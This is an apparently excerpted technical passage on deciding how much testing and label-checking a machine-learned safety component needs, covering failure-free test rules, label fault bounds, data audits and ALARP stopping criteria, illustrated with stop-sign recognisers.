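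To compare the two rules, Littlewood and Wright chose prediction targets that a system would also meet after 4,602 demands without a failure. In the first variant, the probability that the next 46 demands all succeed must be about 99%.

| Failures so far | Total demands to bound the failure rate | Total demands to predict 46 successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 |
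| 3 | 10,041 | 18,481 |
| 5 | 13,104 | 27,734 |
| 9 | 18,778 | 46,239 |

Under the prediction rule, a failure always makes the next test longer than the original one. Even if the software fails on the last demand of the original test, demand 4,602, it needs 9,229 − 4,602 = 4,627 more. The increase is larger when the target covers more future demands. For a target covering the next 1,000 demands, the total after one failure is 9,681.

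Both rules also work when a team runs its tests in batches, which is how most teams run a learned component on a test set. The order of cases in a batch may not be random, so the team has to finish the batch before counting failures. For example, if one case in a batch of 4,602 fails, the team has to run another 2,033 cases under the failure-rate rule.

### Repairs and retraining

Littlewood and Wright assume that a repair leaves the failure rate unchanged, because the removed fault may have caused only a tiny share of the failures. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, cites data from large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each appear only about once in 5,000 years.

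A repair can also introduce a new fault, which could make the system worse without limit. Littlewood and Wright did not model this possibility. Littlewood's cautious answer was to treat repaired software as new and count only the failure-free testing since the last repair.

This caution matters even more for learned components. Correcting a conventional program usually changes a few lines, but retraining can change parameters throughout a neural network, which may alter its output for any input. Suppose a recogniser misses 100 signs in a test and, after retraining, misses 90 on the same images. It may now recognise 60 of the signs it missed before but miss 50 that it used to recognise. The old version's successes are therefore weak evidence about the new one, but the old version's failures are still a reason to suspect problems with the training data and the team's methods.

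After retraining, the team should run a full-size test on new data, and a longer one if the previous version failed early. The prediction rule meets both requirements because each new test is longer than the original. If the team instead adds a separate rule that stops the vehicle when the image is too dark, the model does not change and the earlier results for bright images still apply.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) cites methods that use evidence from before a software change to support claims about the changed version. One of them assumes that the change was an improvement, which has yet to be shown for a retrained component.

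### Using test data more than once

New test data are expensive, so teams want to reuse old data. They can do this safely only if they plan for it and the developers learn very little from each test.

Suppose a team allows itself ten attempts and wants 99% confidence overall. If it tests each version at 99.9% confidence, the chance that any of ten inadequate versions passes is at most 10 × 0.1% = 1%. A test with no failures then needs 6,905 images instead of 4,603, which is still far fewer than ten new test sets would need.

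The team can use the same 6,905 images each time, provided that the group managing the test data tells the developers only whether a version passed or failed. The next version then cannot depend on which images caused the failure. If the developers find out which images the recogniser got wrong, the test set becomes analysis data and the calculation no longer holds.

### Images that are not independent

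All these calculations assume that, for a given failure rate, test results are independent of one another. Littlewood and Wright considered this reasonable for the reactor, where demands are far apart and the system restarts after each one. It is rarely true of images from a moving camera. At 20 frames a second, a camera records 4,603 images in less than four minutes. Perfect results on those images would show only that the recogniser works on one stretch of road in one kind of light.

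If the test set contains m images of each sign, and failures on images of the same sign have a correlation of ρ, then n images are worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Suppose the 100,000 images in the stop-sign example show 5,000 signs, with 20 images of each, and ρ is 0.5. They are then worth about 9,500 independent images. At the same target and confidence level, the recogniser may miss only about 40 of the 100,000 images, not 148. A team that ignored the correlation could accept a recogniser that misses more than three times too many.

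Kläs and colleagues list this correlation among the threats to a test's validity, and say that the assurance case must claim and justify the quality of the test data. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites earlier findings that small departures from independence can change a result significantly. The simplest remedy is to treat each sign as one test, and to count it as a failure if the recogniser would have let the car drive past. If signs on the same drive share the same weather and camera faults, the right unit may be a whole drive. The team then has far fewer tests than images, so it has to plan its data collection accordingly.

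### Test conditions that differ from use

IEC 61508 requires the test cases in this kind of test to have the same distribution as the demands in use. Teams often do not know that distribution precisely, and it may change. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, calculated how much this matters when a system has passed every test. Their bound on the failure rate is approximately

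largest value of (pᵢ / nᵢ) × ln(1/α)

where pᵢ is the share of demands in use that belong to class i, and nᵢ is the number of tests in that class. For a learned component, the classes might be different light conditions.

In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five classes. If each class is as common in use as it was in testing, the failure rate is below 0.001 at 95% confidence. But one class has only six tests, because the team expected it to make up 0.2% of demands. If it makes up 10.2% instead, the upper bound on the failure rate rises fortyfold, to 0.040.

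The reason is that six successes reveal very little. A system that failed on 39% of demands in that class would still have a 5% chance of passing all six tests. If the class makes up 10.2% of demands, those failures alone give an overall rate of 0.102 × 0.39, or about 0.040. (The approximate formula gives 0.051, which errs on the safe side.)

A small number of extra tests in rare classes protects against this. Adding 300 tests to the class that had six keeps the bound at or below 0.0022, even if any one of the five classes becomes ten percentage points more common. Adding 300 to every class, 1,500 in total, keeps the bound at 0.001.

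A team that knows almost nothing about future conditions needs many more tests. Suppose there are five light conditions and any of them might make up half of all encounters. For a target of 0.001 at 99% confidence, the team needs 0.5 / 0.001 × 4.6, or about 2,303 failure-free tests in each condition, and 11,515 in total. That is two and a half times as many as it would need if it knew the proportions.

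This method covers only the listed conditions and allows no failures in any of them. Many learned components fail a few times in any large test, so their developers must estimate a separate failure rate for each condition and combine the rates using cautious assumptions about how common each condition will be.

### Adding evidence from outside the test

Littlewood and Wright's rules assume no prior knowledge of the failure rate. An assessor may have some, for example because a similar component has worked well elsewhere, but few assessors could justify an exact probability for every possible failure rate.

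Conservative Bayesian inference requires assessors to state only the beliefs they can justify. An assessor might be 90% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, with no opinion on how the probability is distributed above or below that value. Of all the distributions that fit this belief, the method then uses the one that gives the worst result. Salako and Muhammad (2025) derived a general solution for the probability that a system will handle the next m demands without a failure, after a given number of successes and failures.

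Suppose the system has handled 4,603 demands without a failure, and the operator wants to know its chance of handling another 1,000 without one. If the assessor was 90% confident before the test that the failure rate was below 1 in 10,000, the chance is about 90% in the worst case. If the assessor was only 50% confident, it is about 86%. Assuming no prior knowledge of the failure rate, as Littlewood and Wright did, gives 82%. In both worst cases, the remaining 10% or 50% of the assessor's belief falls on failure rates of about 3 in 10,000. A system with a much higher rate would probably have failed the test, and one with a much lower rate would be less likely to fail in the next 1,000 demands.

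The 90% is hard to justify because, as Dong and colleagues point out, prior knowledge of this kind is hard to obtain for learned components. A good record with last year's model is only indirect evidence if the team has since retrained it. The method is also conservative only for the claim the assessor has chosen, since the worst-case distribution for one claim may not be the worst case for another.

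Records from use can provide more evidence, but they must be detailed enough. Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that decides whether to intervene in an automated car's driving. Suppose it has made 50,000 decisions, including two unnecessary interventions and two missed dangers. A log that records only the total of four failures does not show how many were dangerous. Salako and Muhammad found that such a log can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to be cautious.

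It can also be hard to establish what the right decision was. If the car brakes and no collision follows, the log does not show whether it needed to brake. Engineers have to work out what would have happened if it had not braked. They often use simulation for this, and the result then depends partly on the simulator.

### A reliability model for classifiers

Dong and colleagues propose a method designed for learned classifiers. It uses computing time to get more information from the images a team already has, by testing many small variations of each one. It has four steps:

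1. Divide all possible inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct answer.
2. Estimate how often inputs from each cell will occur in use.
3. Estimate how often the component misclassifies inputs within each cell.
4. Multiply the two estimates for each cell and add up the results.

The sum is the failure rate in use, and the uncertainty of the estimates provides an upper bound on that rate. Photographs have far too many cells to examine them all, so the researchers first compress each image into a few numbers that describe its main features. They then examine a random sample of cells around existing images. This took about seven seconds per cell for a standard set of small colour photographs, so a sample of 10,000 cells would take about 19 hours.

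The underwater-vehicle study applied the method to a simulated robot that inspects equipment such as pipelines. Its learned component had to recognise six objects in a tank, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the robot's docking cage. The researchers compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the model. Adversarial training made the component more robust and lowered its estimated failure rate.

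A second study used a real ground robot that recognises traffic signs. Adversarial training reduced the model's mean average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and the researchers warned that such a large loss of accuracy could make the component less reliable overall.

The method depends on seven assumptions, some of which could make a component look better than it is. For example, many cells contain no labelled image, so the method treats the model's most common answer in each of those cells as correct. If the model misreads every image in such a cell, the method records no failures there. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption when a model performs very badly in some region, and suggest paying people to label such cases.

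Their introductory example, which classifies points on a square, is another reason for caution. The model misclassified 1.8% of its test points, but the method estimated a failure rate of 0.49%. If the test points are representative of actual use, the ordinary test result is direct evidence of a rate more than three times as high. The published upper bound is 0.4899%, barely above the unrounded estimate, but the researchers' formula gives about 0.88% with the variance in the same table. The published bound would be correct if the values labeled as variances are standard deviations. A team should not use this method to claim a lower failure rate than its ordinary test supports unless it can explain the difference.

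### Choosing which cases to test

Choosing test cases more efficiently can also reduce the number of tests needed. Dong and colleagues cite two methods that do this for neural networks, one by Li and colleagues and one by Guerriero and colleagues. Such methods test more of the cases in which the component is likely to fail, then correct the failure-rate estimate for this oversampling.

Suppose a team has a large stock of unlabelled images and the recogniser has low confidence on 10% of them. It fails on 1% of the low-confidence images and on 0.01% of the others, so its overall failure rate is 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.0001 = 0.00109. If the team labels 5,000 images from each group and weights the results by 0.1 and 0.9, it can estimate this rate about as precisely with these 10,000 images as with 30,000 chosen at random from the whole stock.

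The reduction in tests depends on the recogniser reporting low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. If it misreads signs with stickers on them but reports high confidence, those failures fall in the larger group, where the team is more likely to miss them because it tests a smaller share of the images. The team also has to choose the groups before it sees the results and weight each group correctly.

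Developers of automated vehicles use similar methods to generate rare and dangerous traffic situations in simulation. Salako and Muhammad cite Zhao and colleagues, who argue that such testing needs a stronger statistical basis for its stopping rules and its claims about how realistic the simulation is.

### Targets too strict to test

Very low failure rates are hard to demonstrate, however the test cases are chosen. Showing with 99% confidence that a component meets a target of one failure in 10 million encounters requires about 46 million encounters without a failure. At £0.10 per labelled image, this would cost £4.6 million, and the team would have to repeat the test after retraining. Whether a smaller number of extra tests is worth buying depends on what the team would do with the result.

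Systems that run continuously have the same problem. Littlewood calculates that it takes about 46,000 hours of failure-free testing to show an average of 10,000 hours between failures. Flight-control software may have a target of one failure in a billion hours. At the same confidence level, 1,000 test aircraft flying day and night would need more than 500 years to show that the software meets this target.

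Littlewood also considers whether other evidence could make up for what testing can't show. Good development practice is necessary, but there is little data on how reliable the resulting software is. Even where a mathematical proof is feasible, the specification may be wrong. Running several independently written programs together helps less than engineers might expect, because the programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Two neural networks given the same foggy image may well fail together too.

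If a complex system fails once in 10,000 demands and has a backup simple enough that engineers can be 99% sure it contains no faults, the two together may fail only once in a million demands (0.0001 × 0.01). This assumes that the complex system's failures are independent of whether the backup contains a fault, which is more plausible than assuming that two complex systems fail independently. A learned component could have a similar backup, such as a laser scanner with simple logic that stops the vehicle when anything is too close.

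Releasing the system in stages can also help, because much less testing can support a claim about a short period of operation. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues that ties each stage to a cautious estimate of how likely an automated vehicle is to operate without failure for a limited period ahead.

The remaining option is to relax the component's target by relying more on the rest of the system. The protection software at the Sizewell B nuclear power station originally had a target of one failure in 10,000 demands. According to Littlewood, the experts agreed that the evidence supported only one in 1,000. The station's engineers then re-examined the whole plant's safety case and found that one in 1,000 was enough.

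## When to stop checking and correcting data

Test results are only as reliable as the labels behind them. If an annotator and the recogniser both overlook a faded stop sign, the test counts the miss as a correct answer. A team therefore has to decide how long to keep checking its test labels to make the measured failure rate believable, and how long to keep correcting its training labels to improve the model.

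Correcting training data and correcting test data need different stopping rules, although the EU AI Act places both kinds of data under one duty. A wrong training label matters only through its effect on the model, which a test of the finished component measures directly. Under ALARP, the team stops correcting training labels when the cost of further improvement would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Correcting a test label does not change how safe the component is, but it changes what the team can claim about the component. The team can stop correcting test labels once the component passes the test for the target claim, even with the remaining label faults counted against it.

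The gain from correcting training data also depends on the model. Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers on 5,000 small photographs, 30% of them mislabelled, in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*. They tested the classifiers on 50,000 correctly labelled photographs. Relabelling about a third of the training photographs raised a plain network's accuracy from 64.1% to 68.4%. Its accuracy rose to 70.9% when a better model chose which photographs to recheck, and to 73.6% when all the training labels were correct.

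A network that had first learned from unlabelled images reached 78.7% accuracy with the faulty labels. Relabelling raised this to 80.3%, and fully correct labels would have raised it to 80.7%, a gain of only two percentage points. Learning from unlabelled images had already improved accuracy by more than perfect labels could have for the plain network, so a team should try such changes before paying for large-scale relabelling. But these figures are for average accuracy, so a team would have to repeat the comparison for safety-related failures.

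### Counting label faults against the target

Kläs and colleagues include label faults in the test calculation. An actual failure either appears in the test as a failure or goes unrecorded, and it can go unrecorded only if the label is wrong. Therefore

true failure rate ≤ recorded failure rate + f

where f is the label fault rate of the test data. The test then has to rule out a failure rate of (target − f) instead of the target itself.

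Kläs and colleagues give a stop-sign example with a 0.2% target, tested on 100,000 images at 99.99% confidence. They calculate that a label fault rate of 0.1% lowers the number of misses allowed from at most 148 to at most 63. The other limits below come from the same binomial calculation.

| Label fault rate | Failure rate the test must rule out | Misses allowed in 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|
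| 0 | 0.20% | Fewer than 149 |
| 0.05% | 0.15% | About 105 |
| 0.10% | 0.10% | Fewer than 64 |
| 0.15% | 0.05% | About 25 |
| 0.18% | 0.02% | About 5 |
| 0.19% | 0.01% | None |
| 0.20% | 0 | No result can pass |

At 0.2%, label faults alone account for all the error the target allows. Even a recogniser that missed no signs would fail, and adding ten million images with the same share of wrong labels would not help.

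Many datasets have much higher error rates than this. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined ten widely used test sets and estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, more than 16 times the whole stop-sign target. Even the cleanest set, of handwritten digits, had an estimated error rate of at least 0.15%.

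Kläs and colleagues claim that making label faults negligible usually costs too much. They base this on experience from many data-science projects and on talks with practitioners, and give no cost figures. The claim is plausible where labelling requires experts. Bernhardt and colleagues describe a public collection of 112,000 chest X-rays whose labels came from an error-prone automatic reading of medical reports. Radiologists have since reviewed about 4,500 images in one project and 30,000 in another. Almost anyone can recognise a stop sign, so a full recheck of stop-sign labels may be affordable.

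### Whether the worst case is too harsh

The bound assumes that the recogniser repeats every labelling mistake. If it repeated only one in five, a label fault rate of 0.1% would leave a failure rate of 0.02% undetected. Kläs and colleagues keep this worst-case assumption because images that are hard to label are often hard to classify too.

Northcutt and colleagues provide some support for this caution. On mislabelled test images, larger models reproduced the original wrong labels more often than smaller models, and gave the correct answer less often. The models' training labels probably contained the same systematic mistakes. A recogniser could have this problem too if the same annotators labelled its training and test data.

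A team can look for evidence that the worst case does not apply by checking the recogniser's output on every wrong label it finds, but it would need many such labels. If an audit finds ten and the recogniser repeated none of the mistakes, the team can claim with 95% confidence only that the recogniser repeats fewer than 26% of such mistakes.

It also matters whether a labelling mistake adds a stop sign or hides one. The stop-sign test is meant to use only images that contain stop signs. If the team selects images by their labels, any mislabelled image in the set contains no stop sign. When the recogniser correctly reports no sign, the test records a miss, which makes the recogniser look worse than it is. The dangerous mistake is labelling a real stop sign as something else, and those images never enter the test set. Suppose 100 of them are scattered among five million images without a stop-sign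 label. A random recheck of 3,000 of those five million would find 0.06 on average. The team can avoid this problem by using a map to select images taken near stop signs before anyone labels the images. Overlooked signs then stay in the test set, where an audit can find them.

The other half of the bound can also be too strict, because it counts every recorded failure as real. Rechecking these failures takes little work. If the recogniser has 80 recorded misses and reviewers find that 20 of the images show no stop sign, 60 real misses remain and the recogniser passes at a label fault rate of 0.1%. The reviewers should see these images mixed with others and without the recogniser's answers, or they may resolve doubtful cases in its favour.

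### Auditing the labels

To estimate the label fault rate, a team draws a random sample of test images and has people label them again. The calculation is the same as for a test without failures. If reviewers recheck 2,995 labels and find no fault, the team can claim with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of the labels are wrong. To make the same claim with 99.99% confidence, it needs 9,206 rechecked labels with no fault.

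As in testing, a small audit often fails a good dataset. If 0.05% of labels are wrong, half the permitted rate, an audit of 2,995 labels has only a 22% chance of finding no errors. If it finds one, the team must recheck about 4,740 labels in total, with no further errors, to claim with 95% confidence that the dataset is within the permitted rate. The team should plan the larger audit in advance.

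Kläs and colleagues take the label fault rate as given, but an audit provides only an upper bound on it, and that bound may be wrong. If the test has 99.99% confidence and the audit 95%, the team is guaranteed only 94.99% confidence in the combined claim, so it gains very little from the stricter test. To keep 99.99% overall, the team can run both at 99.995%. The audit then needs 9,899 labels without a fault, and the number of misses allowed falls by only one or two.

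All of this assumes that the reviewers know the right answer. Kläs and colleagues suggest estimating the fault rate from the agreement between several annotators or from repeated measurements, but annotators can agree and be wrong. *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023) lists label consistency (giving the same object the same label each time it appears) separately from accuracy (matching the truth). Suppose the labelling instructions tell people to ignore signs that do not face the car. Every annotator may then ignore a stop sign that a lorry has knocked sideways, although drivers still have to obey it. The labels will be consistent, and auditors who follow the same instructions will miss the error.

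If reviewers detect only a fraction d of the wrong labels, an audit that finds none supports a limit of 0.1%/d instead of 0.1%. When reviewers repeat half of the original mistakes, d is 0.5 and the limit is 0.2%, which equals the entire stop-sign target.

Adding reviewers reduces careless mistakes, but they may all share a misunderstanding. Northcutt and colleagues found that corrected labels were sometimes wrong even when all five reviewers had agreed on them. Auditors therefore need information that the first annotators did not have. For road signs, this could be a survey of the road or later images taken closer to the sign. The team can also deliberately insert wrong labels and count how many the auditors catch, although these may be easier to spot than natural mistakes.

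The audit should cover each class separately, because the fault rate can vary widely between them. In the X-ray collection, radiologists later reviewed 6,669 images for which the automatic reading had recorded no finding, and saw signs resembling pneumonia in 556 (8%). They saw such signs in only 367 of the 808 images labelled as pneumonia. A single average would hide the 8% rate, which matters most for a component that must not overlook illness.

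### Choosing which labels to recheck

Random sampling is the right way to measure the fault rate, but it is a slow way to find faults. At a rate of 0.1%, reviewers have to check 1,000 labels on average to find one fault. They can instead use a model to pick out the labels most likely to be wrong.

Northcutt and colleagues used a method called confident learning, which looks for disagreement between a model and the recorded labels:

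1. Train a model so that it predicts the label of each image without having learned from that image.
2. Compare its predictions with the recorded labels to estimate how often annotators mistake each class for each other class. This gives an estimate of the total number of wrong labels.
3. Flag that many images, starting with those where the recorded label's probability falls furthest below that of the best alternative.

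Five paid online workers then checked each flagged image, or a random sample of the flagged images in the two largest datasets. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. On average across the ten datasets, 51% of the flagged labels were wrong.

| Test set | Images | Flagged | Confirmed wrong | Share of the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10,000 | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
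| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 10,000 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 50,000 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |

For ImageNet, the workers had to check only 11% of the images, and more than half of those labels were wrong. For the handwritten digits, 15% of the flagged labels were wrong, about a hundred times the known rate in the whole set. The shares in the last column are lower limits because nobody checked the images that the method didn't flag, so a team can't use them as its label fault rate in the bound.

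Many of the faults also could not be corrected just by changing the label. Most workers preferred the label that the method suggested in only 1,428 of the 2,916 ImageNet cases. In the rest, they saw both objects, saw neither or could not agree. If competent people can't agree on what a test image shows, rechecking it wastes money. The team should clarify the label's definition or, to be cautious, count the image as a failure.

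The search for faults in test data should use a different model from the component under test. An unrecorded failure occurs, by definition, when the component agrees with a wrong label, so checking where the component disagrees with the labels will never reveal one. Bernhardt and colleagues advise training the fault-finding model only on the test set and using it for nothing else. They also suggest combining several different models, since each misses different faults.

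Their method, active label cleaning, takes account of the cost of each correction. Reviewers label an image until one answer has a majority, so an ambiguous image takes more of their time than a clear mistake. The method ranks images by

score = CE − H

CE = −Σ q(c) × ln p(c)

H = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c)

Here q(c) is the share of annotators so far who chose label c, and p(c) is the probability the model assigns to c. The cross-entropy, CE, is high when the model disagrees with the label, and the entropy, H, is high when the model is unsure.

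Suppose an annotator has labeled two images "no stop sign". The model is 95% sure that the first image contains a stop sign, which gives a score of 3.00 − 0.20 = 2.80. It is only 60% sure about the second, which gives 0.92 − 0.67 = 0.25. Reviewers should start with the first image, because its label is more likely to be wrong and quicker to settle.

Bernhardt and colleagues tested the method in simulations on two datasets, one of 10,000 small photographs with about 51 human labels each and the other of 26,684 chest X-rays. The simulation drew each new label from the answers people had given for that image, so the simulated reviewers made mistakes and disagreed as real ones would. To reach 90% correct labels, random selection needed 2.5 times as many new labels as a plain network for the photographs and three times as many for the X-rays. The best models corrected labels up to four times as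 efficiently as random selection.

These savings do not carry over directly to a safety test set. The simulations started with 15% and 12.7% of labels wrong, and a set with 90% of its labels correct still has a fault rate about a hundred times higher than the stop-sign calculation requires. The last faults are probably the hardest to find. Bernhardt and colleagues accept that consistent mistakes may stay undetected because the model learns them too.

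Their comparison with a standard rule for choosing informative images also supports treating training and test data separately. With the same budget, that rule improved the trained network almost as much as their method (68.3% accuracy against 68.4%) but left the labels much less accurate. It would therefore be reasonable for training data but poor for test data.

Faulty labels can also mislead a team when it compares models on its analysis data. In one experiment, 40% of the labels in the comparison set were wrong. The better model had a true accuracy of 69.9% and the worse one 65.8%, but on the faulty labels they scored 45.9% and 46.5%, so a team would have picked the worse one. Relabelling 10% of the set put the models in the right order, but the gap was only 0.07 percentage points, less than the variation between runs. Relabelling 20% widened it to about 0.6 points. Bernhardt and colleagues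 recommend cleaning evaluation data to an acceptable level before putting any resources into training data. They do not define that level, but the table of allowed misses provides one for test data.

A team can combine targeted cleaning with a random audit. Suppose a model flags 2,000 of the 100,000 stop-sign images and reviewers correct the faults among them. The team then audits 9,899 images drawn at random from the whole corrected set. If the auditors find no faults, the team has established its limit of 0.1% after 11,899 rechecks, about an eighth as many as checking every label once. If they find faults, the model missed some, and the team needs another round of cleaning or a larger audit.

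### Relabelling or collecting more test images

When a component narrowly fails its test, the team can improve the labels or enlarge the test set. Suppose the team has chosen 100,000 images near mapped stop signs, and its audits indicate that at most 0.15% of the labels are faulty. The recogniser can then miss about 25 signs and still pass, but it misses 40. Each new labelled image costs £1, and each recheck of an existing label costs £0.20.

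If the team adds more images of the same quality, the test still has to rule out a failure rate of 0.05%, and the recogniser's recorded rate is about 0.04%. These rates are so close that the team would need about 1.2 million images for a 92% chance of passing. The additional 1.1 million images would cost £1.1 million.

Alternatively, two reviewers could recheck every label for £40,000. Suppose they correct 95 labels, and auditors who also look at neighbouring images then recheck 9,899 at £1 each without finding a fault. For about £50,000, the team has reduced its limit on the fault rate to 0.1%, and the recogniser may now miss up to 63 signs. (The audit could fail. If five wrong labels remain, it has about a 40% chance of finding at least one.)

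Correcting labels can also raise the number of recorded misses. If the recogniser repeated the annotator's mistake on 10 of the 95 images, its recorded misses rise from 40 to 50 and it passes. If it repeated 30 of the mistakes, they rise to 70, it fails, and further relabelling won't help. The bound is based on the worst case, in which every corrected label adds a miss, so relabelling helps a component pass only if fewer of them do.

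When the labels are already good, however, enlarging the test set helps more than correcting labels. With a label fault rate of 0.01%, a recogniser that misses 150 signs in 100,000 narrowly fails, because the limit is about 140. Perfect labels would raise the limit only to 148. If the team triples the test set for £200,000, a recogniser with this miss rate has about a 94% chance of passing. As with repeated tests, the team should plan this extension before it sees any result.

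### Missing and unrepresentative test data

Correct labels are not enough if the test set leaves out conditions that the component will meet. Test data are representative when their important characteristics occur in about the same proportions as in use. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) calls representativeness uncertain at best and in some cases impossible to achieve. Its working group discussed requiring representativeness only of the test data, but the idea remained very controversial among members. The proposal fits how the data are used here, since the failure rate comes from the test data alone.

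Engineers have no standard procedure to follow. Pradhan, Heyn and Knauss (2023), in *Identifying and managing data quality requirements*, a study of automated driving, found no accepted process for defining the data quality that a system needs and testing it continuously. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, propose a process for finding gaps in test data. It appeared in the journal of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional body, but is not a Club standard. It has four steps:

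1. Choose a measure of the data, such as coverage of weather conditions, and identify which kind of defect it can reveal.
2. Calculate the measure, and collect more data if it is below its target.
3. Test the component on the new data. If it performs worse than before, the new data have exposed a weakness and are worth keeping.
4. If necessary, repeat the process with another measure.

A stop-sign recogniser missed 3.33% of signs in its original test set, which contained no snow. With artificial snow added to the images, it missed 32.6%. For a component that finds railway tracks, the test images covered 712 of 714 pairs of listed conditions (99.7%), but the list did not include fog. With artificial fog added, the overlap between the predicted and actual track fell from 57.7% to 43.9%.

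This is debug testing, so the team has to weight each condition by how often it occurs in use to estimate the overall failure rate. If 2% of encounters with stop signs happen in snow, the recogniser's overall miss rate is 0.98 × 3.33% + 0.02 × 32.6%, or 3.9%. Artificial snow may also be harder or easier to see through than real snow. Sahu and Carlan added weather artificially because they lacked the resources to collect new images, and they recommend using real data in an actual project.

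A drop in performance doesn't prove that new data are useful, either. In another trial, Sahu and Carlan altered images until they produced patterns of network activity missing from the test set, and the recogniser missed 98.3% of the signs. These images would score very highly in Step 3, even if no camera would record anything like them. Sahu and Carlan accept that a team must check whether artificial inputs could occur in the operating scope.

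The process ends when each measure reaches its target, but Sahu and Carlan leave the choice of measures to the team, and the best source they offer for the targets is experiments on a variety of datasets. A team could also use the failure-rate calculation to decide when to stop. Kläs and colleagues leave incomplete and biased datasets to later work, but they assume that the component always fails outside its operating scope, and a team could assume the same for a condition missing from the data. The missing condition would then add its share of encounters to the estimated failure rate.

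Suppose the stop-sign test set has no images of sandstorms or of signs lit by emergency vehicles, and records show that these make up at most 0.03% of encounters. If the target is 0.2% and the label fault rate is 0.1%, the test has to rule out a miss rate above 0.07%, so the recogniser can miss at most about 40 signs in 100,000. If it misses 35, the team can stop collecting images for the target claim. If it misses 50, the team can collect images of the missing conditions or improve its labels. Snow makes up 2% of encounters, ten times the target, so the team has to include it in the test set or keep the car off the road when it snows. This method covers only gaps that somebody has noticed, so it would not have helped with the railway fog until somebody added fog to the list.

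### The TRUMPF assurance case for test data

Three employees of TRUMPF, a German manufacturer of machine tools and lasers, worked with Fraunhofer IESE and the University of York on an assurance case for test data. *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) describes the case and pyAC, a tool that lets data scientists write the argument and produce the evidence in the same programming notebook.

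The argument requires that the developers did not use the test data to build the model, that the inputs represent the intended operating scope, and that the labels give the right answer for each input. The team argues for each requirement separately, because meeting one does not make up for failing another.

Each dataset goes through the same five phases as the component. During analysis, the team looks for weak points and corrects them as far as is reasonably practicable. During testing, it estimates how many remain and includes them in the component's test result. So the ALARP claim and the target claim apply to the data as well as the model.

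In the case's worked example, a notebook uses confident learning to flag suspicious labels on traffic-sign images, and people check those labels and correct the wrong ones. The notebook records the method, the data and model versions, and a conclusion about how far the result supports the claim. An outside assessor can read the record or rerun the steps.

Jöckel and colleagues use traffic signs instead of TRUMPF's own data, and their published template leaves the numbers of suspected and corrected labels blank. Their paper therefore gives no evidence of how many faults an industrial team finds or what correcting them costs. A team that adopts the template should fill in those numbers and add the reviewers' hours, because it needs both to argue that another round of checking would cost grossly more than it is worth.

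## Stopping when further work brings little improvement

A team that records what each round of work costs and how much it improves the component can use those figures to decide when to stop any kind of work, including collecting images, correcting labels and searching for better training settings. The paper on the two-claim assurance case proposes this for measures that have no evidence-based target. It recommends stopping at a reasonable saturation but doesn't define how little improvement counts as saturation. The team should set that threshold before it starts, because a team that is behind schedule can call almost any period of little improvement saturation.

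### A procedure for stopping

1. Choose the safety outcome to track, and measure it on the analysis data. For a warehouse vehicle that reads hand signals, this could be false detections per 100,000 encounters.
2. Fix the minimum acceptable ratio of improvement to cost, and the number of rounds in a row that must fall below it before one kind of work ends.
3. Work in rounds. After each one, record its full cost and the change in the outcome.
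4. When enough rounds have fallen below the minimum, spend the next round on a different kind of measure.
5. Stop when every kind of measure worth trying has fallen below the minimum. Then decide whether to give the component its final test or change the system around it.

The minimum ratio comes from the disproportion calculation. Suppose, as with the gesture-reading factory robot, ALARP requires the company to spend up to £9,000 to reduce the rate by one false detection per 100,000 encounters. The team decides to stop a kind of work after two rounds in a row in which that reduction costs more than £9,000.

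| Round | Work | Cost | False detections per 100,000 afterwards | Cost of reducing this rate by one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Start | – | 80 | – |
| 1 | More images | £40,000 | 60 | £2,000 |
| 2 | More images | £40,000 | 50 | £4,000 |
| 3 | More images | £40,000 | 48 | £20,000 |
| 4 | More images | £40,000 | 47 | £40,000 |
| 5 | Correcting labels | £40,000 | 35 | £3,333 |
| 6 | Correcting labels | £40,000 | 34 | £40,000 |
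| 7 | Correcting labels | £40,000 | 33 | £40,000 |
| 8 | New architecture | £40,000 | 32 | £40,000 |
| 9 | New architecture | £40,000 | 31 | £40,000 |

After round 4, the team could have plotted a convincing curve that flattened at 47. Correcting labels then removed a quarter of the remaining false detections and took as much effort as one more round of images. After round 9, the team can stop if it has no other promising measure to try.

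The analysis data must be large enough to show small improvements. Suppose the team has one million recorded encounters. Over rounds 3 and 4, the model stops making 90 false detections but makes 60 new ones. The net reduction is 30, or 3 per 100,000, with a standard error of about √(90 + 60) = 12. The true reduction could plausibly be as large as 5.4 per 100,000. Even then, each reduction of 1 per 100,000 would have cost £14,800, so the team can safely end this kind of work. With only 100,000 encounters, the same rates would be compatible with a reduction of almost 11 per 100,000, at about £7,500 each, and the team could not tell saturation from a worthwhile improvement.

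*Logistic regression models for patient-level prediction based on massive observational data* (2020) reports a problem with rules that stop when a curve becomes flat enough. The fitted curves closely matched the measurements, with a median error below 0.001. But the spread of the errors was also about 0.001, which was the smallest improvement the rule had to detect, so results at that threshold needed caution.

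### An ALARP rule for ending timing tests

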